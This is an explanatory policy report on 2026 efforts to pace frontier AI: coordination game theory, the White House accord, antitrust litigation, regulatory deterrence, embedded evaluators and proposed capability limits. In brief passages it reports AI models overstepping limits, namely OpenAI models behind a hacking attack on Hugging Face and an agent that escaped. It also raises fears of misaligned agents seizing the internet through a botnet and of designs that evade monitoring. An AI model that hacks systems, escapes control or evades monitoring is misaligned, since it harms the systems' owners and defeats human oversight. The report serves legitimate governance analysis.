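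How much a developer loses by waiting depends on whether its rivals wait too, and some did not. Google had four launches in the autumn, but models finish training before they go on sale, so the launches do not prove that it was training a successor in those weeks. However, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which does not suggest a slowdown. When OpenAI announced its August pause, the trade publication PYMNTS headlined its story *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

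OpenAI's pauses fit the marketing theory less well than Anthropic's delay. OpenAI announced the August pause four weeks after disclosing that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and it has since had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. A company is unlikely to choose such events to promote itself, although a pause may limit the damage to its reputation, and OpenAI did present the August one as proof that it keeps its commitment to slow down when necessary.

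A company can also benefit from a delay it would have accepted for safety reasons alone. Anthropic's months without a general release of Mythos probably cost it a good deal, even if the story of a model too dangerous to sell also attracted customers. The marketing explanation is strongest for the 14-day wait and the delayed run, because outsiders can't measure the sacrifice or the safety benefit in either case.

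Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step but ad hoc. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify, and said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. An embedded evaluator could at least confirm a training run's planned and actual start times. However, Zvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

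## How developers formed a coalition to slow down, and how far it held

Nearly all the holds of 2026 were decisions by one company about its own work. In September, though, the heads of rival developers began to talk about slowing down together. The game models suggest this could work better because a developer loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too, although one of them still has to slow down first.

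### How a coalition starts

Suppose there are four laboratories, A, B, C and D. A will slow down whatever the others do. B will slow down once one other laboratory has, C once two have, and D once three have. So A slows down first, followed by B, then C, and finally D.

Now suppose that A also needs one other laboratory to stop first. Then none of the four stops, although they are almost as willing as before. An outsider who saw them all racing might wrongly conclude that none of them wanted to stop. In the 1970s, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described the same effect in riots, where two crowds with nearly the same preferences can behave in completely different ways.

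A and B can solve the problem by signing together. Each then has the one partner it needs, and C and D follow as before. A and B can do this with conditional commitments, which are promises that bind only if enough others make the same promise. A loses nothing by signing first, because it can carry on at full speed until B signs too.

Treaties often contain a similar device, the minimum-participation clause. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together used two-thirds of the chemicals it covered. If the laboratories set the minimum at two, A and B can start at once and the others can join later. If they set it at four, even D can sign straight away, because the agreement will never bind it while a rival races. But a single refusal then blocks the slowdown for everyone.

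A coalition can also unravel, and losing a willing member can do more damage than losing a reluctant one. In the first example, if D, the most reluctant member, goes back to racing after all four have slowed down, the other three still have enough partners to stay. If B, a more willing member, leaves instead, D has only two partners and leaves as well. C then has only A as a partner and leaves too, so A is on its own.

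In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposed a scheme called *Coordinated Pausing*. If tests show that a developer's model has dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which then pause related work. They all resume only once adequate precautions are in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett already saw antitrust law as a major obstacle.

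Under such a scheme, OpenAI's rivals would also have had to pause comparable work after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In practice, each company decided for itself. Amodei later argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, which is close to what Alaga and Schuett proposed.

### The employee letter

In July, employees of frontier developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. More than 1,200 people signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

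The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They left open how dangerous a model would have to be before developers slowed down, and who would decide. This helped people with very different views to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily before the government stepped in.

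The companies learned something useful about each other from the letter, because its signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In the example, A and B would each learn that the other is also waiting for a partner. But most signatories could not commit their employers to anything, and none had to change their work.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

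Amodei's essay of 12 September gave more specific reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical capabilities.

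He proposed three steps. Developers would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, this last step had four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

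Anthropic could therefore admit evaluators without a partner, but it treated agreed limits on speed as a job for the whole industry. This is understandable, since a company may lose its lead by slowing down, while admitting evaluators means giving up some secrecy.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's request within hours, but Miller (2026) says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they endorsed "variations" of it. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. He welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for one, or for an antitrust exemption, before starting work.

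Musk at first replied only "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a large reservation, because Amodei's first worry was AI research inside the companies. Outlook India judged in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan.

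The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia were more doubtful. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He objected to the idea that the technology was so frightening that only a few companies should build it, and argued that safe development should happen in the open.

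### What the leaders signed

On 29 September all six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs*. The two-page document contains four commitments, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes. Each company will:

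1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". All six companies signed the same text, so they differ mainly in how far it was from what their leaders had wanted.

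| Leader | Position before the accord | How the accord compares |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, agreed limits on pace, international coordination | Outside assessment, but no employee-like access and no limit on pace |
| Altman, OpenAI (Greg Brockman signed) | Pacing, embedded evaluators, federal safety requirements | The same gaps, and no federal requirements |
| Musk, xAI | Support for Amodei, but research would probably not slow | Leaves research speed alone; no promise to withhold capabilities |
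| Hassabis, Google DeepMind (Google's Sundar Pichai signed) | Support for pacing, with the details still open | Gives details about controls but not about pacing |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | No need for an industry-wide slowdown | Contains no slowdown |
| Huang, Nvidia | Open development by many companies | Does not limit who may build or publish models |

The two doubters gave up the least. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". He could praise it without changing his mind about slowing down, because it leaves out pacing. As treaty negotiators know well, an agreement can often attract more members if it requires less of them. But the doubters may not be the reason for the omission, since Trump also opposed a slowdown and his opposition would have been enough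 to keep pacing out of the accord.

Even so, the accord got some commitments from companies that had not promised to admit any evaluators. Amodei wrote in November that it advocated steps similar to his own first one. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. One is surely how much outsiders will see. A company could apparently satisfy the third commitment by having an auditor visit once a year to check whether its monitoring software works, but the auditor might never learn that the company had doubled the speed of its research.

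### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow down also agree to compete less. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, is a proposed class action on behalf of other subscribers. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which they say would make subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September but say it began with the employee letter in July.

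The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) highlights two of them. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Together, these statements can sound like an admission that the plan was legally doubtful and a decision to go ahead anyway.

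The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The plaintiffs similarly argue that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous.

But the plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Altman's remark that OpenAI could start work without an exemption may refer only to safety measures that the company could take alone. The plaintiffs' case is also weaker if the companies kept racing.

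Antitrust law also makes conditional commitments risky. Anthropic and OpenAI may both be within the law if each slows down independently. But if they promise each other in writing to slow down on the condition that both do, they solve the problem of who goes first and also give the plaintiffs the agreement they need to prove. A law or a regulator could impose the same condition with much less risk to the companies. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors that lobby the government together.

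Existing antitrust exemptions do not seem to be enough. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. Congress wrote the act for companies that do research together, so it is a poor fit for agreements to slow research down. The law firm adds that even a lawful pacing agreement could raise problems over trade secrets and directors' duties to shareholders.

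Amodei hoped the government would issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, is suspicious of an exemption. Even if he changed his mind, the FTC could promise only that it would not sue. Unless Congress changed the law, customers could still sue for three times their losses.

Trump refused to support any slowdown. He called fears that AI would take over the world a "HOAX" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded indirectly, saying Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Two weeks later Trump signed the accord, but this was hardly a change of mind, because the accord lets companies police themselves.

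The plan was also unattractive to China, whose help the third step required. Amodei wanted tighter export controls and a larger American lead as well as cooperation on safety. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese developers might have welcomed an American slowdown, but they had little reason to join one on those terms.

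### The case against the coalition

Opponents of pacing include some conservatives, start-up founders and developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. They have an easier task than supporters because they only need to keep enough developers or officials out of the coalition, and they don't have to agree on an alternative.

A common charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, almost a year before Amodei's essay, claiming that the company was using fear to influence regulation in its favour. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes much the same argument about the essay, warning that burdensome rules would strangle new companies while Anthropic could easily afford to comply.

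An example with invented figures shows why this could happen. Suppose a rule requires audits and security that cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for a challenger with revenue of $500 million, perhaps enough to put investors off.

Supporters can reply that Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies. A rule that slowed the leaders and exempted everyone else would help smaller companies catch up, which a cartel would be unlikely to want. But a successful challenger would become subject to the rule just as it became a serious rival. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules aimed only at large laboratories let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei talks a lot about aligning AI without addressing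 how to align the officials who could shut it down.

Small companies had a complaint even before the essay. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, which led to a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about its secrecy. A company that cannot read the rules may reasonably suspect that its larger competitors helped shape them.

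Open-model developers could lose more than money under pacing rules, because publishing a model's weights could itself break many of those rules. Once the weights are published, developers cannot withdraw the model, monitor its users or make customers wait two weeks before using it for research. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, those companies would have a commercial reason to favour pacing rules. But developers' lack of control over published models is also the safety problem, so open models would conflict with pacing rules even if no closed developer stood to gain.

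Critics also object to the choice of evaluators. The American Conservative notes that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has helped fund METR. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. None of this shows that METR or Accenture has hidden anything. The payment to Accenture is the bigger concern, because a company that earns so much from one client may hesitate to criticise it.

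The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) attacks Amodei's record instead. In 2019, when he was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but the model now looks primitive and did no great harm. This is a fair reason to be sceptical of his forecasts, but it is less relevant to the Hugging Face attack, which had already happened when he wrote his essay and which METR investigated separately.

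Some critics want more regulation than Anthropic's opponents do but still reject the company's leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf would treat the antitrust problem as a reason for a public authority to set the pace, while The Blaze would see any such authority as a threat to innovators.

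### Releases after the pledge

If the coalition had slowed its members down, we might expect them to have released fewer new models that autumn. The table lists the main recorded launches by companies that had endorsed pacing, from the day of Amodei's essay to early December.

| Date | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
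| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon announced, with restricted access at first |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Four Gemini 4 models, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but was still widening access to GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release before the essay. Google announced Argon one day after Pichai signed the accord. It also claimed that Neon ranked first on a coding index, so it was still competing.

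Several of these models had probably finished training before 12 September. None of the launches broke a promise, because the coalition had never defined what pace was too fast. A company could endorse pacing, release a new model every month and still claim to have kept its word.

A better test is whether any company slowed down because another had, and there is no clear case of that. OpenAI paused for 11 days after an agent escaped, and Anthropic delayed its next training run without making the delay conditional on its rivals. The laboratories decided separately and, in the example's terms, needed no partner for a pause of that length. Their decisions may have made it easier for others to slow down, but Google's launches suggest that Google did not.

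### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise of embedded evaluators did spread between companies, since Altman matched Amodei's commitment the same day. It is also easier to check than a promise to slow down.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company hardware, office space and access to its systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de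 empleado* (2026).

Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant influence over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR probably had some bargaining power, because Anthropic had publicly promised to admit evaluators and named METR as an example.

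The ban on seeing model architecture could matter a good deal. If Anthropic adopted a design like GPT-6 Astra's, which critics fear could make agents harder to monitor, METR might notice that its monitoring worked less well but be unable to find out why.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. METR is the only organisation with the highest level of access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks, but those examiners represent authorities that can penalise a bank. METR can only publish what it finds, so its warnings have little force of their own, though they may give regulators and journalists much better evidence.

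OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's commitment as a promise. The October findings by METR and Redwood Research came from an earlier pilot review, so they do not show that OpenAI has kept its September promise. By 2 December, thezvi credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with giving evaluators some access, but not full access.

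Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised less when they signed the accord, which requires an outside assessment but does not require them to give an evaluator a desk and a laptop. They have until 31 December to hire auditors, so it is too soon to say that any of them has failed to comply.

Anthropic has also moved technical staff to safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens have moved and more than 100 will follow, while La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* says the 100 have already moved. Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking its word.

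A lasting slowdown may not need all six companies at first. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. If so, the two could start together, like A and B in the example, and tolerate Google's absence for a while. But if Google is as close as its claims suggest, each of them may also need Google as a partner. Amodei no longer relies on voluntary cooperation to bring everyone in. In his November essay, he argued that a single company could endanger the public by failing to comply, and asked Congress to make the rules compulsory for all frontier developers.

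## Tools to deter a company from moving first while laws are pending

Congress is unlikely to make Amodei's rules compulsory before 2027, if it does so at all. Until then, regulators and courts have to rely on their existing powers. Under the deterrence condition, such a power restrains a company only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that someone imposes it, exceeds what the company gains by moving first. The penalty must also come soon enough to matter, and most of the available penalties take a long time to impose.

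### Orders and fines from the European Commission

The European Commission has the broadest written powers over frontier models. Since August, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers under Article 91 of the EU AI Act and test their models under Article 92. It can also ask a developer under Article 93 to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of a model in the EU or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

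An outside warning can trigger these powers. A panel of independent scientists may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The office can impose penalties, which the panel cannot do itself.

The AI Office can send a request within days. A fine takes much longer because the Commission must first hear the developer, and the developer can then go to court. Under a comparable law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the platform X in December 2023 and announced a fine two years later. A developer can also release a model only outside Europe.

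A company could argue that these powers don't cover a model that is not yet on the EU market, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, which could leave training and internal use outside the Act. But the Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count the large pretraining run as the start of a model's life and expect developers to manage systemic risk from then on. If the narrow reading prevails, a company whose unreleased model broke out of a test would be accountable to the Commission only for the models it already sells in the EU.

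### Broken promises and the FTC

In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, the FTC can open a case without a new AI law. The agency must show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them.

A company usually pays little for a first offence. The FTC typically settles for an order that tells the company to keep its word, and in 2021 the Supreme Court closed the FTC's main way of recovering money in court. The company faces heavy penalties only if it breaks the order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, but it came eight years after the original complaint.

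This tool also penalises only companies that make promises, so strict enforcement may lead developers to write vaguer policies. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause was probably not deceptive, because the company announced it. Promises about internal training are especially hard to enforce this way, since customers may not care about them when they buy a subscription. Investors may care more, and they can sue over misleading statements now that Anthropic has listed its shares.

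### Export controls as leverage

The Commerce Department can act much faster. It can write to a single company and require a licence for exports of a particular technology without making a general rule first, as it did with Anthropic in June. Wilfully ignoring such a letter is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Since giving controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export even inside the United States, the department can also disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers.

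The Cato Institute objects that officials have too much discretion. The Export Control Reform Act supports this objection because it exempts their decisions from most ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

Official discretion also weakens deterrence, because the threat of a penalty gives a company reason to wait only to the extent that waiting makes the penalty less likely. Suppose the penalty is 100 and officials will impose it with a probability of 30% if the company releases its model. If a company that waits is safe, releasing the model raises its expected penalty by 30. If officials might penalise it anyway, with a probability of 25%, releasing raises the expected penalty by only 5. A clear rule about what triggers an order would restore most of the deterrent effect without a larger penalty.

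### Liability and insurance

Victims can sue a developer after an accident, and a court can award damages if the developer failed to take reasonable care. Such cases take years, and a company cannot pay more than it is worth. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to keep this liability in place even for companies that comply with the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He does not think liability alone can ensure safety, and Zvi agrees because the incentives are misaligned.

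Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for the risk of a release before any accident happened. If a release had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 million for full cover. If ten more weeks of work reduced the chance to 0.2%, the premium could fall to $20 million, so the company would save $80 million by waiting. An insurer could also refuse cover until an outside laboratory had tested the model.

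But insurers have little data for pricing such risks and may prefer to avoid them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. California's and New York's frontier laws do not require developers to carry insurance.

American nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance, and after a major accident at any plant, all of them contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give every developer a financial reason to object to a rival's reckless release. However, US law also caps the nuclear operators' liability, which weakens deterrence for the worst accidents.

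### How large a penalty has to be

Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion by the end of July, or $1.25 billion a week. The other assumptions in this example are invented. Suppose each week of lead from an early release is worth 10% of weekly revenue, or $125 million, to a company of this size, and a regulator wants it to wait 12 weeks. Waiting would then cost the company $1.5 billion, so to deter an early release, the penalty multiplied by its probability must exceed that amount.

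| Penalty | Size | Probability needed to make waiting pay |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | Not enough even if certain |
| Maximum EU fine, 3% of turnover, paid at once | $1.95 billion | 77% |
| The same fine paid after three years, discounted at 15% a year | $1.28 billion | Not enough even if certain |
| Order that stops half the company's sales for 18 days | $1.6 billion | 93% |
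| The same order for 12 weeks | $7.5 billion | 20% |

The last two rows count all lost sales as a loss, assuming the company must still pay for its computing power. That assumption is roughly realistic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in 11 months, many with commitments lasting years.

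The estimate of the EU fine is probably too high, because the Act bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1% of its current revenue. The insurance saving of $80 million would cover the cost of less than five days of delay.

If the company's rivals had to wait too, each week of lead might be worth only $25 million. The whole delay would then cost the company $300 million, and a chance of about 15% of an immediate EU fine would be enough to deter it from moving first. A regulator can therefore deter the company as much by making rivals wait as by making the fine five times as large.

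### Evaluators and tests before release

A fine also depends on someone discovering the breach, and embedded evaluators could help most by doing this. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents and assess training as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Because they are there all the time, nothing has to trigger a review. They could notice a problem within days, before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

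A company can ignore an evaluator with little consequence unless someone else acts on the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". But if evaluators reported to a regulator, they could make existing penalties much more effective. In the example, if they raised the chance of an immediate EU fine from 20% to 80%, the threat of a fine would be enough to deter the company. Evaluators would fail if the company could choose what they saw or end the arrangement after a bad report.

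Government testers face a similar problem under the voluntary framework in June's executive order, which gives them at most 30 days of early access to a model. If they need six weeks to establish whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, their report will be inconclusive after 30 days, and the company can go ahead as planned. Even skilled testers therefore deter little if they must meet a deadline and cannot block a release.

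The test may still matter later. If the testers warned the company in writing and it released the model anyway, victims could use the warning as evidence that it failed to take reasonable care. A company might also avoid a release it would have to defend to customers and senators. These deterrents are uncertain and probably weak for a company that fears losing its lead.

A rule that nobody may release a model until the tester approves it would reverse the incentives. The developer would have a strong reason to hand over its data quickly, because each missing document would prolong its wait. But officials may delay too much, because they get blamed for approving a dangerous model but rarely for delaying a safe one.

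In June, Amodei proposed a similar system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would undergo mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism. A year earlier, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) had pointed out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies had largely set their own risk thresholds, and argued that government, academia and civil society should help set them.

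### Amodei's five principles

The November essay extends these powers from release to training and internal use. Amodei wants a federal law with five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
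3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would check a company's safety practices, much as bank examiners do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable new model to develop the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency could stop the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

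Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry, thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even if no danger was imminent. He calls this the essay's most far-reaching idea. Amodei also asked for a defined administrative procedure to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions, which would address part of Cato's objection to export controls.

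According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let an agency extend it. The faster a company can build models, the more the wait slows it. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each model and cannot start the next until a 90-day wait is over. The wait doubles the cycle to 180 days, halving the company's speed. If AI shortens the building time to 30 days, the wait lengthens the cycle from 30 days to 120, cutting the company's speed to a quarter. Even if building took no time, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four models a year, while Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow 26.

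In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A company might also split its progress into steps too small to trigger the rule. Ten successive improvements of 3% compound to 34%. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a full wait. It would also need evaluators inside the company, since outsiders cannot see which model is helping with the research.

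AI was already doing much of this work when the proposal came out. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A day before the essay, Google DeepMind had credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement. The main reason to put the rule into law is that Anthropic's own wait does nothing to slow Google.

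In September, Amodei had considered another method for the fifth principle, which was to limit the computing power that companies spend on capability research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A limit on computing power is easier to measure but, like the common rule in Gan's model, it slows every company whether or not its safeguards are good. Capability thresholds depend much more on the quality of the tests.

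Amodei also wants Congress to protect the American lead while companies slow down. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. If these bills worked, an American company would lose less to Chinese rivals by waiting, so a smaller penalty would be enough to restrain it.

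Some critics consider the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Zvi supports the principles but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He also asks how the tests and audits would be enforced. The power to block a training run is a good way to enforce them if the agency has staff who understand the results and is willing to use that power against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

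### OpenAI's limits on capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. They want standards that restrict how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

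To locate the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gave the actual next tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its average loss and perplexity are

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He published some of OpenAI's figures even though they help its competitors. He thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

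Mint's *Explained* lists four problems that he admits. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any specific task that people care about. It also misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, either. Suppose it is 1.0 and a model improves from 1.2 to 1.1. The measured loss falls by only 8%, but the model has eliminated half of its avoidable error. A small drop in loss near the minimum could therefore reflect a large gain in ability.

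The way a developer splits text into tokens also affects the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. The model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, while the one that uses 80 longer tokens has a perplexity of e^2.5, or about 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not the differences in data.

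A more serious problem is that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in OpenAI's own figures, despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of it. Later models did improve substantially on this measure, so it could still help detect the next large jump.

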